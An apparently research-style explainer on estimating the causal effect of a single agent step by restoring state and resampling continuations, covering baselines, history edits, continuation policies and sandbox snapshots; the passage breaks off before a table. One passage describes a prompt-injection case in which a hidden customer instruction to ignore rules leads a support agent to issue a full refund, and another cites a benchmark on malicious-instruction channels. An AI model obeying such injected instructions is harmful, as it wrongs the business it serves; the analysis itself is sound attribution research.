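# Measuring the causal effect of an agent's step by resampling what follows it

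## What it means to measure the effect of one step

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. Given a bug report, it might list the files in a repository, open two of them, run the tests, edit a function and submit the change. The agent's *policy* is the model together with its sampling settings. The policy determines how likely each next action is, given what the agent has seen so far. The choice of action is usually partly random, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. A *step* is one unit of the run that somebody could alter, such as a tool call, a message or a sentence of reasoning. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its steps, tool results and final outcome. The *prefix* is everything in the trajectory before the step under study.

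The outcome of a run is often just a pass or fail, known only at the end, when hidden tests run on the submitted code or a checker inspects the final state of a database. The agent may have taken many steps by then. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent tried to fix each of 150 real software bugs eight times, and its runs averaged 61 steps.

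The effect of one of those steps is how much it changed the agent's chance of passing. We can measure it directly by going back to the moment before the step, running the agent many times with the step and many times with something else in its place, and comparing how often it passes. Each run of the policy from such a point to the end is a *continuation*, also called a rollout.

### One result for many steps

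In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the difficulty of distributing "credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it, in a passage quoted in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026). A pass at the end of 61 steps is weak evidence about any one of them. *What Makes a Good Move?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a useful move can precede a mistake and that later play can make up for a poor move. Luck can also affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, new in town, who plays a mediocre game of soccer and wins because her teammate Megan is strong. The simplest learning rule then makes everything Alice did more likely next time, including her mistakes.

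Training methods for language models often behave this way. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, runs the same task several times and credits every token of a run with that run's reward minus the group's average. Zhang (2026) points out in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a pivotal choice of tool and a trivial bit of formatting therefore receive the same credit. Some finer methods train a second model to predict the final result from the partial run, and credit each step with the change in the prediction. Others ask a language model to read the transcript and grade the steps. All of these methods produce a *credit score*, which is any number assigned to a step as its share in the outcome, whether or not anyone intervened on the step.

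Such scores need a check from outside the transcript, as a small proof in Zhang's survey shows. Suppose an agent takes action 0 when a hidden fair coin shows 0 and action 1 when it shows 1, and every recorded run succeeds. In one world, action 1 always works, while action 0 works only when the coin shows 0. In another, action 0 always works, while action 1 works only when the coin shows 1. Both worlds produce the same logs. But switching from always taking action 0 to always taking action 1 raises the success rate from 50% to 100% in the first world and lowers it from 100% to 50% in the second, so even the sign of the credit cannot be determined from such logs, however many there are. Real transcripts carry more information, but judgements based on them are still often wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake in failed runs, then restarted the agent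 before and after each marked step. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step.

### Value, action value and advantage

The terms for describing what a step is worth come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Let s be the situation just before a step, which consists of what the agent has seen, the state of its environment, and how many steps it has left.

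- The *value* V(s) is the expected outcome when the policy continues from s. With pass/fail outcomes it is the probability of success.
- The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected outcome when the agent takes step a in s and the policy chooses everything after that.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

V(s) is the average of the action values Q(s,a), weighted by the probability π(a|s) that the policy picks each step a: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). Advantages therefore average to zero over the policy's choices. A positive advantage means that the step was better than the agent's average choice in that state.

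A toy problem from Li and colleagues shows what the advantage captures and what it misses. An agent that picks uniformly at random first chooses one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, its last action decides the reward, 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. On the "luck" branch, the reward is a coin flip whatever the agent does. Just before the last action, V is 0.5 on both branches. The right final choice on the skill branch has Q = 1, so its advantage is +0.5. Any final choice on the luck branch has Q = 0.5 and zero advantage, even in a run that ended with a reward of 1. These values are what we would want, but the first action also has zero advantage, since a random agent does equally well on either branch. Li and colleagues regard this as a fault, because only the skill branch offers a later choice worth getting right. Their objection is fair if we want to know what the branch could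 be worth to a better agent, but zero is correct for this one.

We can also track the value through a run. On a failed run, it starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at 0, so the drops from step to step, minus any recoveries, must add up to the pass rate. For example, if the agent solves a task 60% of the time, the net drop over a failed run is 0.6. Shen and colleagues use this identity to divide responsibility for a failure among the steps. They note that in a deterministic environment, the drop at a step is exactly the negative of that step's advantage.

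### Steps that accompany success

If finished runs that contain a certain kind of step pass more often, the step may not be the reason, because whatever led the agent to take it may also have led to the pass. Comparing finished runs would, however, take far less compute than resampling.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. It writes a short script to reproduce the bug on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, but the script has no effect on whether it solves the task. Runs with a script still pass 78% of the time, compared with 42% for runs without one. This 36-point gap comes entirely from task difficulty.

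In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used ActBench, a corpus of 24,000 recorded runs, to study which channel delivers the malicious instructions that lead agents into unsafe actions. Responses from outside services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's builders had placed them there in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval that included 1, so the data show no effect of the channel in either direction.

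An *intervention* removes the ambiguity by setting the step from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) writes P(y|x) for the probability of outcome y among cases where one sees x, and P(y|do(x)) for its probability when one makes x happen. The invented script has a large effect on P(y|x) and none on P(y|do(x)).

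In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) define the effect of an agent's step as the expected difference in outcome from intervening to choose one step rather than another, with the prefix held fixed. Hidden task difficulty can influence the agent's choice only through what the agent has already seen, they argue, and the prefix contains all of that. The argument needs a complete log, and it fails if the agent's software has compressed its earlier context in a way the log does not preserve. He and colleagues also explain that when a judge has the whole transcript, taking the later steps into account biases the comparison, because those steps are partly consequences of the step in question.

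### The procedure

The measurement has five parts.

1. Restore the prefix, so that the agent's context and its environment are as they were just before the step.
2. Keep the original step in one arm of the comparison and alter it in the other.
3. Continue many times from each arm, to the end, under the same frozen policy.
4. Score every continuation with the same checker.
5. Subtract the average score of the altered arm from the average score of the original arm.

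With K continuations in each arm and Y for the score of a continuation, the estimate is

effect = (1/K) Σ Y(original step) − (1/K) Σ Y(alternative step).

This estimates the *step effect*, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), where a is the original step and a′ is the stated alternative. If the alternative is a fresh draw from the policy, the second average estimates V(s), so the step effect is the advantage. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls that redraw the null intervention because it changes only the random draw at that step.

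The policy stays frozen so that the arms differ only in the step being tested. According to Zhang's survey, if both arms start from the same restored state and share the continuation policy, step limit, scoring rule and treatment of randomness, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the contrast between the two steps. Changing one of these conditions in both arms, for example by continuing with a stronger model, changes the quantity being measured.

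*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models diagnose failed runs, implements each part of this measurement. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. To restore a state, the software re-executes the recorded actions from the beginning and verifies that every tool result matches the record byte for byte. It then executes the proposed replacement action, and the same agent continues from there five times. A checker compares each final state with the correct one, including refund amounts to the cent. The benchmark reverses the subtraction, to replacement minus original, because it rewards repairs.

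Suppose a bug-fixing agent reads the test file at step 3. With that step kept, 14 of 20 continuations succeed, a rate of 0.70. With step 3 redrawn from the policy, so that the agent may open another file or start editing at once, 11 of 20 succeed, a rate of 0.55. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, meaning that reading the test file at that point raised the chance of a fix by an estimated 15 percentage points over what this agent would ordinarily have done. A different alternative would give a different figure, and with 20 continuations in each arm, chance alone could produce a gap this large.

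The measured effect of a step reflects everything that happens after it, including the agent's own corrections. If the agent nearly always notices a mistake and undoes it two steps later, the mistake will show almost no effect on the outcome, however bad it looks in the transcript.

The 20 continuations that keep the original step are needed because the recorded run is only one sample of what can follow that step. Suppose the true pass rates in the example are 0.70 with the original step and 0.55 without it. Using the recorded outcome in place of the first rate would give an estimate of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 if the run passed and 0 − 0.55 = −0.55 if it failed. Over many runs chosen without regard to their outcome, these estimates would average to the true effect, 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.15. But people who diagnose failures start from failed runs, so they would get −0.55 every time, and a step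 that helps would look very harmful.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), an audit of credit scores in a text-based household game, re-executes the original action for this reason. Canale and Soulis call the rerun a "paired placebo" because it accounts for the agent's chance of recovering unaided, along with any effect of the restart itself. That chance was not negligible in their 78 failed runs, all on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three attempts. They reran the agent's own action five times from an early point in each run, and discarded as test items the 16 runs in which the agent then succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

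### From backgammon to agents

The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where players judged a position by playing it out many times with new dice rolls, at first by hand. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, had a parallel computer do this during play. For each legal move, the program played many games to the end, using a learned evaluation function to choose the moves for both sides. It then took the move that had won most often. This program won 75% of the time against one that chose its moves with the evaluation function alone.

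*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) stated the method in general form, which is to estimate the action value, the expected reward of taking action a in state x and following a fixed policy afterwards. One weak player in the paper lost 0.52 points a game to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network backgammon program. When it chose moves using rollouts in which the same weak player made every later move, the loss shrank to 0.01. Rollouts took a lot of computation because a typical position has about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by about 0.01 points. Telling them apart takes 10,000 or more trials per move unless the program drops hopeless candidates early. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises the textbook result that choosing by exact action values never does worse than the base policy. Galperin had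 already noted, however, that if the policy that plays out the games systematically overlooks some strategy, the rollouts can overlook it too. The same is true of continuations sampled from an agent.

A second line of work assigns credit among several agents. "Difference rewards" compare the team's reward with what it would have been had one agent taken some default action, which normally requires an extra simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids these simulations by training a network to predict action values for a team of StarCraft units. To credit one unit, the method takes the predicted value of the team's joint action and subtracts the average predicted value over all the actions that unit could have taken, weighted by its policy, while holding the other units' actions fixed. The result is that unit's advantage,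 estimated from learned predictions, whereas resampling would use executed runs.

Mesnard and colleagues also wanted to remove the effect of luck. In their soccer example, the baseline for judging Alice should include Megan's skill, which Alice could not have known beforehand and did not cause. They also draw a distinction that applies to every number in the five-part procedure. Action values estimate what would happen if the agent took a given step, with fresh randomness afterward. A counterfactual is what would have happened in that same run if the agent had taken a different step and its luck had stayed the same. Ordinary continuations do not estimate this. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) moves toward estimating it for language-model agents by sharing the random noise between the two branches, for tools that are deterministic or have cached results.

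Language-model agents have also made it practical for more people to run counterfactuals. Foerster and colleagues worked in a tradition that assumed this required special access to the environment. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) observes that for some agent teams, the written record of a run contains its whole state. Anyone with such a record can rerun it from any point. Rerunning still does not determine which default action to compare a step against, a choice Foerster and colleagues had found hard to make in general.

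## Choosing what the step is compared with

The estimate of 0.15 for reading the test file compares that step with a redraw, in which the agent chooses its next step again from the same point. Other comparisons give different estimates, and running more continuations will not remove the differences. To leave sampling noise aside, suppose we know what the bug-fixing agent might do at step 3 and how often it fixes the bug after each choice.

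| Possible step | Probability that the policy picks it | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tests | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Read the documentation | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rewrite the code globally | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value just before the step is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The next table gives the effects of reading the tests and of reading the documentation, each against five alternatives.

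| Alternative | Effect of reading the tests | Effect of reading the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the policy | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 | 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 |
| Redraw excluding the original step | 0.70 − 0.325 = 0.375 | 0.40 − 0.614 = −0.214 |
| Plain mean of the other two steps | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Best other step | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |
| Forced global rewrite | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |

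All ten figures are correct. Reading the documentation is worse than what the agent usually does, no different from the plain mean of the other steps, and much better than a global rewrite. So even the sign of a step's effect can depend on the alternative it is compared with. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) points out that the choice of alternative is ambiguous when an agent has more than two actions. The paper compares each action with what would normally have happened, which gives the advantage.

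### Redraws with and without the original step

A plain redraw can return the original step. In the example this happens 60% of the time, and those continuations succeed as often as the ones that kept the step, which pulls the difference towards zero. Redrawing until a different step comes up excludes the original.

The two results have a simple relation. Write Q̄ for the average action value of the other steps, weighted by how often the policy picks them. The value before the step is then

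V(s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) + (1 − π(a|s)) Q̄,

and subtracting it from Q(s,a) gives

A(s,a) = (1 − π(a|s)) × (Q(s,a) − Q̄).

The advantage is the exclusion contrast multiplied by the probability that the agent would have done something else. The advantage of reading the tests is therefore 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves a more general form of this identity and infers that, for the same contrast, a rare action has a larger advantage than a common one, which helps to offset the greater number of common actions in the training data.

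Comparing the step with a redraw also means we don't have to decide which steps count as different. Suppose the agent has two commands for reading the tests, which it uses 40% and 20% of the time, and both lead to success 70% of the time. The advantage of using the first command is 0.15 whether we count the two commands as one step or two. Its exclusion contrast, however, falls from 0.375 to 0.25 if we count them as two, because the second command becomes one of the alternatives. The contrast with the plain mean falls from 0.45 to 0.30 for the same reason.

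Researchers who exclude the original have drawn this line in different places. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train coding agents with an exclusion contrast, and reject a redraw only if it repeats the original tool call. They also draw the alternatives at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour the likelier options. If it acted on whole steps in our example, the documentation's share of the alternatives would rise from 75% to about 83%, and the contrast would shrink from 0.375 to 0.35. (In their method it acts on one token at a time.)

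Exact matching would be of little use for sentences of reasoning, because a model can express the same idea in many different words. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) convert sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, and keep only the redraws whose similarity to the original is below the median for their dataset. Tool calls can also be near-duplicates. When the search agents in *Same Luck, Different Choice* issued an alternative query that retrieved the same documents as the original, the final score differed only 4.1% of the time.

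### Fixed lists and best alternatives

Averaging over a list of alternatives gives each one the same weight, however unlikely the agent was to choose it. Zhang's audit of credit scores in a household game uses four fixed alternatives per turn, which allowed Zhang to measure the same contrast twice, with independent continuations, and see how well the results agreed. But the measured effect depends on the list. If we added a fourth option with a success rate of zero to the bug-fixing example, the mean of the alternatives would drop from 0.25 to 0.17 and the effect of reading the tests would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, although the agent had not changed.

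The alternatives can also come from a baseline policy. Li and colleagues consider three in their work on Shapley values. A uniformly random baseline shows what an action contributes relative to random behaviour, and a fixed reference policy shows the improvement over that reference. The agent's own policy, which they use throughout training, shows whether the action mattered given what the agent typically does.

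For repairing a failed run, the best alternative is more useful than any average. Suppose the agent read the documentation and the run failed. Against the plain mean of the alternatives that step has an effect of zero, yet switching to the tests would raise the chance of success by 30 points. Zhang sets out the accounting. Let F be the success rate with the original step, M the mean over the alternatives and S the rate with the selected alternative. Then

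S − F = (S − M) − (F − M).

Here the credit of the original step, F − M, is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. The whole gain of 0.30 comes from S − M, which is how much better the selected alternative is than the average one, so a step with no credit can still be an excellent place to intervene.

In practice nobody knows which alternative is best, and the one with the highest success count in a small sample has probably been lucky, so its count will on average overstate how good it is. Zhang therefore used one set of continuations to select alternatives and another to measure their success.

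### Near-certain steps

As π(a|s) approaches 1, the advantage approaches zero, whatever the exclusion contrast is. Suppose the agent read the tests 99% of the time and divided the remaining 1% between documentation and rewriting in the same proportion as before. The exclusion contrast would still be 0.375, but the advantage would be only 0.00375, because nearly every redraw would repeat the original step. *Same Luck, Different Choice* assigns an exact repeat a difference of zero without running it, since the two branches share their randomness and must end identically. Such repeats become more common as training makes the policy more certain.

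A step can be necessary even if its advantage is near zero. An agent that has finished its patch will almost always submit it, so submitting has almost no advantage, even though the run would fail without it.

Excluding the original step from the comparison would show how much depends on it, but if the agent chooses that step 99% of the time, it takes about 100 draws on average to get a different one. The different step may be a malformed command or some other oddity, which is a poor guide to the agent's normal options. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* skips such predictable steps by considering only those where the entropy of the tool call, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, exceeds 0.4. Zhang counts a turn as undefined if the game does not offer four distinct alternatives. Both rules seem better than recording a zero, because they distinguish steps that have no effect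 from steps that have no alternative.

### Forced steps

Researchers who still want an effect estimate for a near-certain step can force a specific alternative and report which one they used. Shah treats this as one of five interventions on an agent's run. The other four are resampling the step, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to a different model from that point on.

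These comparisons test different things about the same incident. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, and the support agent looks up the order and then refunds it. Redrawing the decision shows how often the agent would issue the refund again. Forcing the agent to consult a manager shows whether that action would have prevented the refund. Replacing the result of the order lookup tests that result's influence, and editing the customer's message tests the influence of the hidden instruction. Substituting a different model shows whether that model would have resisted the instruction.

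A forced step can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached on its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. By this definition, even a sentence the same model wrote is off-policy if it comes from a different context. They found that off-policy insertions, including handwritten ones, changed models' decisions less than on-policy ones did. A small effect from a forced step may therefore partly reflect the model ignoring text that does not fit.

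On-policy alternatives have the opposite limitation. If the agent would never choose the right step on its own, redrawing won't produce it, and only forcing that step can show that it would have worked.

### Cutting the run and deleting the step

Removing step 3 by cutting the record just before it is the same intervention as redrawing the step. When the agent continues, it still has to do something at step 3, and it chooses that action from its policy. In our example, 60% of the truncated runs would read the tests straight away.

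Deleting the step while keeping the later text is a different intervention, which measures how much the agent still relies on the step's text, given everything that followed. Any later choices that the step caused would remain, so the comparison could not measure the step's influence on them. The agent's later messages might also discuss a failing test that appears nowhere else in the record.

Bogdan and colleagues did something similar inside a model. They blocked all attention to one sentence of its reasoning, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling measures the total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. Across 20 reasoning traces, the two measures had an average rank correlation of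 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The agreement is real but weak, as one would expect, since the measures capture partly different things.

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the recorded response fixed. It masks words in the prompt and measures how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to its original response. The method can divide this change among the masked words, but it cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route, because the model never generates a new response.

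Truncation removes a step only once. An agent that opens the documentation at step 3 may still read the tests at step 5, and the 40% success rate after reading the documentation includes any runs where it does. The effect of 0.30 against that alternative therefore measures the benefit of reading the tests at step 3 rather than later or never. To find out what happens if the agent never reads them, we would have to block the tests at every later step too. Macar and colleagues do the equivalent for written reasoning by resampling again when the removed content reappears.

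### What the agent sees and what has happened

Many steps change both the agent's record and its environment. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file by mistake, and succeeds 20% of the time from there. If we erase the mistake from its history but leave the file missing, it succeeds only 10% of the time, because it has no record of what to repair. If we go back and prevent the deletion, it succeeds 60% of the time. The deletion therefore lowers the success rate by 40 points, even though having it in the record raises the rate by 10. Somebody who edited only the history would measure just the 10-point gain, and might conclude that the deletion had been useful.

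Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw this distinction in causal terms. Editing the history while holding the environment fixed estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent is shown, given the environment's current state. They warn that a cleaned-up history and a damaged environment would not naturally occur together. Measuring the total effect of the mistake requires restarting from before it happened, or using a comparison arm that changes both the history and the environment.

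They sort edits to the history into four classes:

- repairing errors in the record, or substituting a correct history;
- attributing the same text to a different source;
- substituting neutral or idealised text of the same length;
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there.

The apparent source of a text can strongly affect how a model responds to it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models saw identical wrong claims either as their own earlier thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. They explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere. To show the effect of the environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in one repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correctly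 reset repository, but 36.5% when they started from the repository as earlier work had left it.

Altered tool results raise the same issue. If we replace a failing test report with a passing one, the code is still broken, and the agent may find out by running the tests again. Output is the only effect of a command that just reads a file, but if a command writes to a file, a consistent alternative has to change the file as well as the output.

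### The policy that finishes the run

The success rates in our example are for one continuation policy, meaning one agent with one set of sampling settings. If that policy stays fixed, every continuation samples the same quantity, and the result is well defined for that combination of step, alternative and continuation policy.

The effect may differ if a stronger model continues from the same point. Suppose the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time after reading the tests, 85% after reading the documentation and 30% after a global rewrite. Compared with the best alternative, reading the tests now has an effect of 0.05, down from 0.30, perhaps because the stronger model finds the failing test later anyway. The effect can also be larger for a stronger model, since a weak agent may read a test that pinpoints the bug and be unable to use it.

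How the run is finished can change which kinds of steps appear important. When Bogdan and colleagues made a model answer immediately after each sentence, sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effects. When they let the model finish its reasoning, and compared each sentence with resampled sentences that had a different meaning, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more. A calculation that the answer depends on may still have little effect in the second test, because an earlier plan had already made the model almost certain to do it.

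Some of the dependence on later behaviour cancels when we subtract one arm from the other. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns 1 or 0 at each step, with no influence on which states come next. The action value of a step includes all the rewards the agent collects later, so it shifts whenever the later policy changes. The advantage stays the same because it is the difference between two values that include the same later rewards. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, they found that advantages changed less than action values between training updates. They expect this stability to fail in tasks where actions lead into completely different branches. A choice between reading a test and rewriting the whole codebase seems to be such a case.

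Training makes the problem unavoidable, since the policy changes while the measurements are being used. CVT-RL, a training method for agents from Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, names the continuation policy in the definition of credit. For a history h, an action a and an intervention k that replaces a with gₖ(a), the credit is

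Δₖ(h,a) = E_μ[Y | h, a] − E_μ[Y | h, gₖ(a)],

where Y is verified success and μ is a frozen copy of the model that finishes both arms. CVT-RL picks up to eight steps in a run and applies four interventions, which are deletion, neutral paraphrase, substituted evidence and altered tool output. The frozen model completes four continuations for each. Automatic checks reject edits that break a tool's format or do not fit the context. With these checks, 5% to 7% of the edits were unlike anything the model would normally encounter, compared with 13% to 17% without them.

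Meng defines the four effects separately, then combines them with weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. Because the weights add up to 1, the combined credit is also a step effect, in which the alternative is one of the four edits chosen at random with those probabilities. Agents trained on this combined credit succeeded 78.9% of the time on average across question answering, household, science and web tasks. A baseline that received the same continuations but learned an ordinary process reward from them reached 75.4%. Training with any one of the four interventions alone gave between 74.7% and 75.6%, about the same as the baseline.

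Meng replaces the frozen model with the current one every 200 training updates. By each replacement, the measured credit had drifted by 0.021 on average. Replacing the model every 100 updates reduced the drift to about 0.012, and replacing it every 400 raised it to between 0.034 and 0.039 (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). Average success stayed between 77.5% and 78.9% at all three intervals. Even so, Meng states that none of the measured effects equals the total effect under the policy that training eventually produces.

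The same work bounds how much a step effect can change when the policy is updated. Suppose that in every situation the probabilities that the new and frozen policies give to any set of actions differ by at most ε, and that at most L steps remain. If the distribution of alternatives is held fixed, the step effect can change by at most 2Lε. With 20 steps left and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.40, more than enough to reverse the 0.15 effect of reading the tests. This is a worst case, and the drift that Meng measured was far smaller. But an old measurement may have the wrong sign even after a small update, and checking it requires new continuations from the updated policy.

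## Restoring the agent and its environment at the chosen step

So far, we have assumed that each continuation starts from the agent's exact situation before step 3. This is easy to arrange for a model that only writes text. Its next word depends on the text so far, so we can copy that text up to the chosen sentence and let the model continue. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that going back added almost no overhead in early question-answering tasks, because the agent only had to shorten its prompt. But a coding agent deletes files, installs packages and edits code, and shortening the prompt doesn't undo those changes.

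Suppose the bug-fixing agent read the tests at step 3 and edited the faulty function at step 5. If we cut its text back to step 3 but don't restore the repository, the agent will start again on code it has already partly repaired. Both arms will succeed too often, and the difference between them will probably shrink.

The state that has to go back with the text includes:

- files, including installed packages, caches and temporary files;
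- running processes, with their memory and open files;
- the clock, which affects timeouts, dates and login tokens;
- random streams, the sequences of pseudo-random numbers that programs draw from;
- remote services, such as databases, mailboxes and websites.

Restoring only some of these can create a situation that never existed. If we roll back the files but not a running Python session, the session still holds the contents of files that are no longer there. Dong and colleagues note that the widely used coding-agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the repository with the version-control tool Git, which does not restore running processes.

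### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment's state. Dong and colleagues timed several ways of saving and restoring snapshots of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. They tested these on a search over possible bug fixes, in which the agent repeatedly returns to earlier states.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent, re-execute its actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
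| CubeSandbox (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox (changes only) | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Running 20 continuations in each of the two arms requires restoring the step 40 times, which would take about nine and a half minutes with the first method, 17 seconds with E2B and less than a tenth of a second with DeltaBox.

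DeltaBox is faster because most of the process memory and file data stays the same from one step to the next. On average, a step altered 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, the system freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, so going back only requires switching layers. To save the process, it keeps a frozen copy and later clones it. The clones share memory until one of them writes to it. When restoring, the system switches the files before the cloned process resumes, so the process never runs against the wrong files. The system can also start many continuations from one snapshot at once. It started up to 64 clones, each with private files, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per clone.

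A snapshot restores only what its designers chose to save. DeltaBox does not save the operating-system kernel of its virtual machine or files outside the task's repository. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime whose checkpoints omit the state of outside providers and any tasks still in progress. When somebody forks a checkpoint, the runtime also discards the model's pending actions and removes expired, revoked and limited-use permissions. These rules are sensible for security, but a forked agent might then lack a permission that the original agent had at the same step, and its success rate could fall for that reason alone.

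### Re-execution, recordings and simulated tools

We can rebuild the state instead of saving it, by starting from a clean environment and executing the recorded actions again without calling the model. This works with environments that don't support snapshots. It also recreates state that a snapshot might have missed, as long as every action has the same result the second time. The time this takes grows with the length of the prefix. In the timings above, re-executing actions took about half of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

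Re-execution fails if a command depends on the time, a random number or a web page that has since changed. Canale and Soulis's check of every tool result would catch this, unless the change was in something the agent never looked at. A weaker check compares only the instructions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss a study by Min and colleagues that returned to 590 points in runs on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. Before comparing two arms, the study checked that both had the same hash (a short fingerprint) of the task and the recorded code. Two arms can pass that check and still be in different states, because the hash doesn't cover the state that running the code produces. Nobody has measured whether the 590 pairs of states matched.

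Another option is to play back recorded tool outputs without running the tools. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the failure benchmark Who&When Pro uses playback to reach the point where it injects an error. Playback suits the prefix, where the agent's actions are already fixed. But after the altered step, the agent may make a tool call that isn't in the recording, such as searching for "date offset bug" when the original run searched for "timezone parser". Returning the nearest recorded result would give the agent the output of a different search. Returning an error would mostly penalise the altered arm, since its continuations tend to differ more from the recording.

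Agents can quickly diverge from a recorded run even when nobody has changed anything. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran episodes of a customer-service benchmark with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls departed from the original sequence, which left about one comparable call per episode.

A simulated tool can answer new queries because it computes a response to whatever the agent asks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten such tools, covering contacts, calendars, email, weather and other domains. Identical inputs always gave identical outputs, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Shah also uses mocked tools, and treats real tools with side effects as out of scope. The weakness of this approach is that it only measures a step's effect in the simulation. If a simulated search engine never times out, for example, a step that prepares for timeouts will appear useless.

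### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the step under study comes just before the agent emails a customer. Measuring its effect with 20 continuations in each arm could send 40 emails, and restoring the sandbox would not recall any of them. Re-executing a prefix that contains an email would also resend that email.

Dong and colleagues separate remote operations that an agent can safely repeat, such as downloading a package, from those that change something elsewhere, such as writing to a database. They list three remedies for the second kind, all of which need cooperation from outside the sandbox: transactions the service can cancel, outputs held back until later, and compensating actions that reverse the effect.

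For email, holding back the output is usually the best of these. The tool can put each message in a private outbox, where the checker reads it at the end of the continuation. This doesn't work if the agent has to wait for a reply, so somebody then has to simulate the recipient. Compensating actions are a poor substitute because they rarely restore the earlier state. Reversing a refund corrects the balance but leaves two entries in the account history, and the customer may already have seen the money arrive. *Agent libOS* keeps its records of external effects when it restores an earlier state, which is right for an audit because the effects themselves remain.

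### Identical snapshots, different runs

Checking a snapshot by comparing hashes of restored copies can go wrong, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed. They built their own snapshot layer for AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of tool-using tasks. Instead of a language model, a fixed script containing the right answers continued each run, so any difference had to come from the environment.

With the benchmark's random tool failures turned off, the researchers restored five copies of each state and compared their hashes. All 144 checks passed. When they deliberately changed a single field in a snapshot, the check detected the change all 45 times.

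They then turned on the failures for 24 states, chosen to cover six task domains, two levels of difficulty and two points in the run. Each tool call failed with probability 0.05 in one condition and 0.20 in the other. The program decided whether a call failed by drawing the next number from a random stream, but the snapshot did not record the run's position in that stream.

For example, suppose a call fails when the random number drawn for it is below 0.05, and the stream for a given seed (its starting value) begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.71, 0.40, 0.88. The live run makes three calls before the snapshot, so its next two draw 0.40 and 0.88 and succeed. A restored process with the same seed starts again at 0.62, and its second call draws 0.03 and fails. Five copies restored this way will all fail on that call, so they will agree with one another but not with the live run.

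The experiment produced this pattern. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the continuations differed.

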